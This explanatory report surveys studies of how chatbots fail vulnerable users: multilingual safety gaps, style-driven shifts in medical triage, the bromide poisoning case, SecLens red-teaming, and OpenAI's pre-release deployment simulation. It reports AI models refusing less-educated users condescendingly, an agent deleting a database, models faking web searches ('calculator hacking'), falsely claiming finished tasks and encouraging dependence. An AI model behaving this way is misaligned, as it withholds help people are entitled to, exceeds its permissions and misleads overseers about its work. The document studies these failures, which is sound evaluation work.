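The summaries currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it may extend the method to other high-risk areas, such as biology and cybersecurity. It did not mention delusions in which the user says nothing about hurting anyone, though several of the reported cases began that way.

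## What changes when the user writes in another language, a dialect or an unusual style?

Developers write most of their safety examples in English, and much of a model's safety training consists of short exchanges. A user's first message in Bengali or Swahili may differ from that training as much as a long conversation eventually does. Writing in Bengali is not unusual, since the language has about 285 million native speakers.

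### Why safety training carries over only in part

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model learns its languages in the first stage of training, while the later safety training concentrates on English. A model can therefore write a fluent answer in Thai despite having seen few examples of how to handle a dangerous question in Thai.

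The first stage is uneven too. Deng and colleagues called a language high-resource if it made up over 1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. With less text to learn from, a model understands the language less well and is more likely to miss what a message implies.

The way software splits text before a model processes it may add to the problem. The software uses fragments from a fixed list, which favours sequences that were common in the training text. A common English word is often a single fragment, while a word in the Amharic script may be split into many, so the model has to work out its meaning from fragments it has rarely seen. None of the studies below measured how much this contributes to unsafe replies.

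*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal computations for the pattern that accompanies a refusal in English. Harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of that signal in most combinations of language and model. The paper concludes that the models represent the dangerous idea but don't connect it to refusal. The signal could also be weak because the models understand these languages less well, and both explanations are probably partly true.

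Refusals may also depend on particular English wording. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on neutral prompts about demographic groups, and the model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. The refusals were mistakes, so the model served Swahili speakers better here. But a model that reacts to English phrases rather than their meaning could also miss a real danger described in Swahili.

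### The 2023 experiment

Deng and colleagues distinguished people who deliberately exploit languages that safety training neglected from people who write in those languages and get unsafe answers unintentionally. To test the unintentional case, they had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, then sent them to two OpenAI models without any jailbreak instruction. Software translated the replies back into English, and GPT-4 graded them. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

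| Language of the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| Bengali alone | 28.25% | 12.70% |

In one example, a benign user asked how to hide self-harm from other people. ChatGPT's safety training worked in English and Chinese, but its replies in Thai and Swahili were unsafe.

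Most of the other prompts are ones that few sincere users would send. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the 315 from a collection that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, and the other 15 from similar material in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The rates show how well refusal carried over from English in 2023, not how often ordinary Bengali speakers came to harm.

### What tests of newer models found

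The gap has since closed for some models. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran the test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. On average, 24.5% of replies were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no difference between the two groups of languages.

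Mistral Large 3 still had a gap of 8.8 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had one of 17.4. The paper states that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed within one point, but its list gives 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model with a small gap isn't necessarily safe, because it may fail equally often in every language.

A smaller test of the same Llama model had a similar result. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the model gave unsafe replies to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Software did both the translation and the grading. The highest rate on any subset was in Yoruba, with six unsafe replies out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker checked that result.

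The most detailed recent test, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. A language model drafted scenarios set in particular countries, and people from those countries checked whether they were realistic. Each scenario came with two safe and two harmful requests. The safe requests make the test more useful here than a set of translated attacks, because they show what happens to people with a legitimate question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded the replies to the African-language prompts and to their English versions from 0 to 100.

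| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI, open) | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

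The best model scored 3.3 points below a perfect safety score in the African languages and 1.2 points below in English. The open models did much worse, which matters because anyone can build a product on them.

Many replies in the African languages failed to help with a harmful request only because they were garbled, incomplete or off topic. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a model look safer than it is. Such a reply counts as a success in a test of attacks because the attacker gets nothing useful, but it leaves a person in crisis without the help they asked for.

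Training on the dataset's prompts and model answers made Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, better at sorting African-language prompts into safe and unsafe. Its F1 score, which counts both missed harm and false alarms, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, where 100% is perfect. This supports the idea that a shortage of safety examples in these languages causes part of the gap.

Differences also appear between languages with plenty of training text. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) asked GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to rate how severe a person's depression was. Both models underestimated the severity more often when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English. A lack of training text is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese has plenty. The researchers suggest that the models also absorb social attitudes associated with a language.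 The models did score higher on questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness when prompted in Chinese.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. That figure may exaggerate the differences between languages if it requires all 12 to agree. Even if each language independently produced the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would do so for only about 12% of prompts (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). The share of safe replies varied by over 17% between languages, which is a better guide to the size of the problem. Some models also refused harmless prompts in less common scripts.

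### Weak graders in the same languages

Tests can miss a model's failures in a language if the grader also handles that language badly. Many tests use guard models as graders, which are trained to sort prompts or replies into safe and unsafe. Companies also use them as filters in live products. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one recent guard model covers 119 languages and another 17, but their multilingual training data is largely machine-translated from English. A guard model trained on such data learns how English speakers describe danger, translated into other languages.

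In AfriGuard, nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on sorting African-language prompts into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used families, mostly missed harm, while others mostly flagged safe messages. The small Llama test described above used a Llama Guard model as its grader, so its count of unsafe replies may be too low.

General-purpose models do better as graders, but they also lose accuracy outside English. Lee and colleagues compared 14 models with human judges on the same set of tasks, using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When the prompts were translated from English into Korean, agreement fell for 13 of the 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5, the best grader in English, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. The tasks were requests about national security threats, and Korean has far more training text than Hausa or Twi,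 so the size of the drop and the ranking may differ for conversations about distress or for those languages.

The obvious remedy is to have people check a sample, but this requires native speakers who know the subject. Deng and colleagues instead had people label machine translations of the replies, arguing that judging safety doesn't need high-quality translation. That is reasonable for a reply that gives instructions for a weapon, but less so for a message whose danger lies in an idiom.

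### One request for help in two languages

A warning sign in one language can disappear in another. In an invented example, a woman in Mexico has not left her bed for a week and wants to stop seeing her therapist. In English, she might type, "I can't see the point of going on. Help me write a message to cancel my therapy." In Spanish, she might type, "Ya no le veo sentido [I don't see the point of it anymore]. Ayúdame a escribir un mensaje para cancelar mi terapia."

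The Spanish phrase means roughly "I no longer see any point in it". *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish and US English, lists it among the indirect ways people in Mexico express distress. Taken literally, though, "it" could mean the therapy. The English message includes a phrase about going on, which makes the wider meaning easier to spot.

The warning sign can be missed at several points. A model trained on hundreds of crisis examples with the English phrase but few with the Spanish one may take the Spanish literally and write a polite cancellation. A guard model trained on translated English data may pass the message because none of the translations used that idiom. If the tester then translates the conversation into English for grading, the grader reads "I don't see the point anymore" followed by a request about therapy, and may rate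 the reply as helpful. These failures can happen even though Spanish is one of the languages with the most training text.

A model that notices the distress can still give the wrong help. A person in the United States can call 988, but a person in Mexico needs a local service such as Línea de la Vida or SAPTEL. EMPATH's scoring rules require a resource that fits the user's country, and they list local idioms so that the grader can recognize them. Chacón Sartori, who works at the company MindSurf, didn't compare how often models catch the same signal in the two languages, so the example illustrates how the failure can happen but not how often it does.

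### Dialect, second-language English and writing style

Many people write to chatbots in English that is unlike the edited English of most training text. The grammar, fluency, spelling or tone may be different, and there is different evidence for each.

There is little direct evidence about dialect. Earlier research found that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes, but none of the studies here tested requests for help in a dialect. A model could plausibly miss some of the meaning. In African American English, "I be thinking about it" means that the thought keeps coming back. A model that reads this as a mistake for "I am thinking about it" would miss that the thought recurs, which matters a great deal if the thought is about suicide.

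Second-language English has a consistent but small measured effect on the quality of replies. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models on 190,911 prompts for writing tasks that varied in fluency but kept the same intent. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with replies that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Surface mistakes explained less of the difference than word choice and the way the writer organised the request. The study didn't measure harm.

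In an older experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) told the model about the user instead of changing how the user wrote. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, they put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most when the person was both.

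Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the refusals to less educated users. Claude sometimes declined to answer because the question seemed outside the person's life experience, though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

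Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question, but chatbots now store facts about users between conversations, so a model may well receive such a description without the user typing it. The three models are also old, and researchers would need to repeat the test with current ones to know whether the effect persists.

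The clearest evidence of possible harm concerns style in medical messages. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed the writing style or the gender mentioned in 61 generated cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or get a resource such as a lab test.

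Because a model's advice varies between samples, the researchers subtracted the variation they saw when they resent the unchanged message. The table gives the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed, in either direction | Wrongly moved to managing at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dramatic or colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
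| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The rows for typos, spaces and lower case are the most convincing, because a simple program made those changes and they could hardly alter the medical content. A language model rewrote the colourful and uncertain versions, and a rewrite can make symptoms sound different. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related study, warns that changes of style may hide or downplay clinical information.

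When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Under most of the changes, the models also wrongly advised against seeing a clinician more often for women than for men. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the patient's gender and grouped the cases by the gender the model guessed.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the main result as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home. The paper reports an increase of about 5 percentage points, and the 7 to 9% figure includes changes of advice in both directions. Another language model labelled the recommendations, and only 60% to 80% of the cases had a reliable clinician's answer to compare with.

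In MedPerturb, language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the style or the patient's gender changed. This makes it harder to argue that models respond differently to a frantic message only because it carries different medical information.

### What a multilingual average can hide

In the medical test, overall accuracy on the written cases did not change, even though more patients wrongly received advice to stay at home. An average over languages can hide one group's failures in the same way, and readers cannot detect them from a system card that reports only a single multilingual score.

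*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a safety benchmark with 670 prompts in each of four languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages, on a scale where 1 is safest. The overall score understates the drop from English because it includes the English prompts. The average for the other three languages must be about (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49, which is 0.16 below the English score, and one of the three could be lower still.

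GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. Scores are rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded overall score could be as low as 0.995, which would mean about 13 complete failures in 2,680 prompts. If all 13 were in one language, the failure rate in that language would be 2%. A score for each language, or the worst-group rate across languages, would show whether failures are concentrated this way, but only for the languages that the developer chose to test.

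Separate scores can also mislead if they combine different kinds of failure. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had overall scores within 0.74 points of each other on EMPATH's ten-point scale, but differed by up to six points on single measures such as crisis handling. Each model had only one conversation per measure. When Chacón Sartori repeated the conversations five times, even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10, so some of the differences between the models may be due to chance.

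## What goes wrong with sincere but unusual requests?

A short message in standard English can still get a harmful reply if the person's purpose or condition is unusual and the model answers as it would for most people. The model may lack a fact, fail to ask a question, or be too confident in a wrong judgement. Developers need a different remedy for each error.

### The man who replaced his table salt

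A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis. His symptoms improved over a three-week stay.

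Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe how this happened in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, but all the advice he found was about cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

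The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know exactly what he asked or whether the reply contained a warning. Based on the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they suspect the reply was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply also included bromide. The reply mentioned that context matters, but it included no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account plausible, but he may have received a different reply.

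"A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes a man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors could not see his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and it did not ask why they wanted to know. If his question resembled theirs, the answer was acceptable chemistry, but the model needed to ask whether he planned to eat the substitute. Hardly anyone tries to remove chloride from their diet, so a model that assumes the question is about chemistry or cleaning will nearly always be right. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation, since the dangers of bromide are well documented. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, and US regulators removed bromide from medicines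 between 1975 and 1989.

OpenAI responded that, under its terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. This hardly fits the case, because the man was experimenting with his diet and had no condition to treat. The company also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such training won't help if the model mistakes a question about food for one about chemistry.

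### Emergencies that do not look like emergencies yet

The bromide case is a single incident with no transcript. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test, run in January 2026, of how OpenAI's health product judges how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as lab results and another with only symptoms and history. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, and in some prompts added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the recommendation. This produced 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 replies.

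ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. In the half of the scenarios that had a single correct answer, it was right in 93% of replies when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, but in only 48% when the patient needed emergency care. It also sent 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor.

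ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in the other 52% of the emergency replies (33 of 64), which covered only two conditions. It did so in 28 of 32 replies about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further test with four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it chose the emergency department all 128 times.

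In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. Measurements showed slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. Breathing hard normally lowers that level, so a raised one is a sign that breathing is starting to fail. The replies instead treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

In the diabetic case, some replies correctly named ketoacidosis and noted that it could get worse, but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five errors came from the version with lab results, so the extra information led to worse advice. Several of these replies cited the normal results as reassuring. A peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* thought the missed emergencies probably reflected the distribution of the training data. The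 perfect score on classic emergencies suggests that the model has trouble with emergencies that still look mild.

The researchers also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis notice in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario where the person had identified a method, the notice appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt had no lab results and in none of the 16 when it included them. In two other scenarios with an identified method, the notice never appeared. Lab results have little bearing on whether someone will attempt suicide, so the notice's appearance did not match the level of danger.

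### OpenAI's objection and a retest

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The objection is reasonable because the researchers' prompt required an answer even if the model would normally ask for clarification. It is weaker for the diabetic case with full lab results, where the model had the facts it needed.

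*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic variant of the same scenarios, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two language models converted free-text answers into the four triage levels. The table covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, with 48 replies per row, except the second row, which has 24.

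| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Letter with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original prompt without answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

In free text, every answer that counted as not urgent enough fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category, and many were safer than that label suggests. For a diabetic patient who described only symptoms, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A doctor on the team reviewed a small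 sample, judged nearly all the replies safe, and did not agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

The original 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product fails real patients. The retest doesn't show that the product is safe either, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region, where it was unavailable. A conditional plan also helps only if the patient follows it. But newer models seem to have improved on at least one case. With the original prompt, all 12 of their replies recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with measurements, compared with 3 of 16 from ChatGPT Health.

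OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT to US users on 23 July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A month earlier, it had said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, performed about as well as its frontier models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). That comparison doesn't show whether Health in ChatGPT would now handle the asthma case correctly. Ramaswamy's team wants further tests on children's care, medication safety and languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

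### Psychiatric emergencies without the usual signs

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric cases. They put every relevant fact into one message so that the chatbots didn't need to ask follow-up questions. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In their explanations, they often recognised that the person was getting much worse or could no longer protect themselves, but they chose the lower level because a familiar sign, such as active suicidal intent or violence, was absent.

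When the researchers sent the same messages again, the chatbots gave nearly the same ratings. The chatbots therefore probably missed most of these emergencies consistently, which resampling would not fix.

The opposite error, rating a case as too urgent, was far more common and accounted for 763 of the 786 wrong ratings. Some of these may reflect real ambiguity, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. A language model wrote the messages, which were unusually complete, with a median of 564 words. People in crisis seldom write so clearly, and changes in style alone can shift medical advice.

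### Saying more than the user asked

Users in the triage tests asked for a judgement and sometimes got a wrong one. Chen and colleagues studied secondary risks, in which the model does the task but adds something harmful or guesses at a wish the user never expressed. To find these risks, they built a search program called SecLens and a set of 650 harmless instructions, each paired with a harmful behaviour that might accompany the answer.

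SecLens uses an evolutionary search. It starts from prompts modelled on examples known to cause trouble, sends them to the model under test and scores the results. A harmful addition has a weight of 1 and completing the task has a weight of 0.2. If a detector finds the prompt unnatural, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 is subtracted. SecLens keeps the best prompts, swaps clauses between them, replaces single words and tests the new versions. It stops when a prompt passes the risk threshold or the search reaches its limit.

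The table gives success rates for six of the nine text models, as judged by three language models. Human judges reached similar figures. Random sampling was the simplest search method that the researchers compared with SecLens.

| Model | Excessive response, random | Excessive response, SecLens | Speculative advice, random | Speculative advice, SecLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.2% | 58.4% | 10.5% | 50.7% |
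| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 67.5% | 15.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.3% | 69.4% | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.1% | 68.1% | 20.9% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.5% | 75.8% | 23.8% | 67.5% |

These percentages are much higher than the share of ordinary users who would get a harmful reply, because the researchers chose the topics for their risk and the program searched for bad outcomes. They are closer to evidence about the realistic worst case, if benign users could plausibly write the prompts. That is uncertain, because the score weights harm ten times as heavily as naturalness. Some of the harms are also mild, such as an unrequested remark that some people are irresponsible.

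The prompts exploited weaknesses that models share. The ones SecLens found using GPT-4o also worked on Llama 3.3 70B in 45.7% of cases and on Qwen2.5-32B in 44.1%.

These rates come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. Secondary risks may be much rarer in the newer models, but only rerunning the tests could show this, and the training incentive behind those risks may persist.

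An unrequested addition can do more damage when the model acts as an agent and runs commands as well as writing text. A person can ignore bad advice, but a deletion takes effect before anyone has read the reply. In tests on agents that handled databases, SecLens succeeded between 49.4% and 58.5% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues also cite a real incident in which a coding tool from Replit deleted a database while helping to modify code.

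### Help that suits somebody else

Advice that is harmless for most people can hurt the particular people a product serves. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after reports that it had advised people recovering from eating disorders to restrict calories (Salmani and Lewis, 2026, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*). Users also reported that it repeatedly advised them to lose weight and weigh themselves often. Many dieters get such advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

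Salmani and Lewis describe Tessa as rule-based, meaning it followed prepared rules and did not generate new text. If so, the failure did not require a large language model. Nobody needed to ask Tessa's users anything to know that they might have an eating disorder, because the service was meant for such people.

A language model may also keep recommending a helpline after it has closed, because it learned the number from its training text. The person who calls gets no answer, but a grader who checks only whether the reply includes a helpline would pass it.

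### Which remedy fits which error

Missing or outdated facts are the simplest to fix. A company can have the chatbot look up helplines in a list that staff keep current, and test whether the numbers work. More training on how to show concern won't correct a number that is out of service. The operator of a specialised service like Tessa can also exclude advice that is dangerous for its users, even if it might be safe for other people.

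If the model has the facts but doesn't know the user's purpose, it has to ask, or give an answer that covers the dangerous purpose. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about replacing chloride intends to eat the substitute. Asking why would delay the other 9,999 by a few seconds and might save that one person from poisoning. A short warning that bromide is unsafe to eat would take even less time. Questions are only worth asking when the answer could change the advice, because a chatbot that questions everyone about everything would soon become useless. An agent about to delete data should always get confirmation, and a backup protects the user if the agent fails to ask.

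Tests have to let the model ask questions before it answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in conversations where the patient's answers are fixed in advance, and call this the most important missing experiment in the field. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses the ChatGPT Health test alongside a randomised trial with members of the public. He argues that the decisive test will be triage of real patients, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

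Overconfidence is harder to fix, because the model already has the relevant facts and doesn't ask for more. A safeguard that refers people to a human whenever the model is unsure would have caught none of the missed emergencies in the psychiatric test, because the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, as they did in 95.6% of all ratings.

Changing how the model turns its assessment into a recommendation looks more promising. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that most chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well but set different cutoffs between the levels. Adjusting the cutoffs for each chatbot improved accuracy without missing more emergencies, though the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3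 Instant then scored 90.0%, compared with 74.2% for free-text answers without the instruction.

A developer could also make a chatbot more cautious in general, but it would then raise more false alarms. Among the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of the other cases more (rank correlation of −0.73). People who repeatedly get urgent advice for minor problems may stop trusting it, even in a real emergency.

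## Can replaying real conversations show how a new model will fail?

Researchers designed the medical scenarios, the translated prompts and the simulated people with delusions to test for problems they already suspected. A company that runs a popular chatbot can also draw on its records of what people wrote to its previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which feeds past conversations to an unreleased model and grades its replies.

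### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI samples user messages from recent conversations with the model it currently offers. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection. It cuts each conversation right after the sampled message and discards whatever came later.
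2. The unreleased model receives the rest, including the older model's earlier replies, and writes the next reply.
3. A program searches the new replies for kinds of failure that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

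Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 forty messages about a divorce, and the sample includes the 27th. GPT-5.4 receives the first 27 messages and GPT-5.2's first 26 replies, then writes the 27th reply. The grader judges only that reply.

The forecast uses the old model's conversations x to estimate the new model's average rate of one kind of failure, A = E[f(x)]. The rate after release is the same average over the new model's conversations. The two can differ if people use the new model differently, or if f in the simulation differs slightly from f in the live product, for instance because a web search returns different results.

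### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. Graders based on GPT-5 looked for 20 kinds of failure. Most involve forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, or dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Three directly concern vulnerable users: unsafe help with self-harm, replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs, and replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot.

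Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; those for earlier models were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved their software and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results from real use. These final forecasts came too late to inform the release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that got their rough order right would have a high correlation.

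The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards, made up of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In 13 cases the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the system card test predicted seven (54%). Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where the models had perfect scores, so the test couldn't register any change.

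None of the 13 cases concerned self-harm, because its rate never changed that much. The comparison also left out delusions and dependence, because the difficult prompts gave no comparable scores for them. So the 92% is direct evidence about hate, harassment, sexual content and wrongdoing, but only indirect evidence about people in crisis.

The second method was to assume that the new model would fail exactly as often as the previous one. This did about as well as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. It was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on only three of the nine whose rate changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so the simulation still provides information that the old rates cannot. The table gives five of the forecasts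 for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging dependence on the chatbot | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

For all three kinds of failure that matter most for vulnerable users, the previous model's rate predicted the new model's rate better than the forecast did. The forecast's errors were small for two of them. For dependence, the forecast was slightly below the old rate, but the observed rate was two and a half times the old rate, so anyone relying on the forecast would have had no warning of the increase.

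The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched for something. That forecast was off by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference between that replay and real use must come from the simulation software. The software caused most of the large errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replica of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for dependence was off by a factor of three, which is more than 2.5, so the software must explain part of that error too. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replies and the software that runs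 ChatGPT.

An accurate forecast does not show that the grader is accurate. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all dangerous replies would do so both times, and the forecast would still match the observed rate. False alarms also matter when failures are this rare. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 50,000, it would add two cases per 100,000, over half of the observed rate for self-harm.

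A failure rate can also be low over all traffic but high in the conversations that matter. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If all 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 were responses to such messages, GPT-5.4 failed on about 7% of them. The two figures come from different months and different detectors, so the 7% gives only a rough idea of scale.

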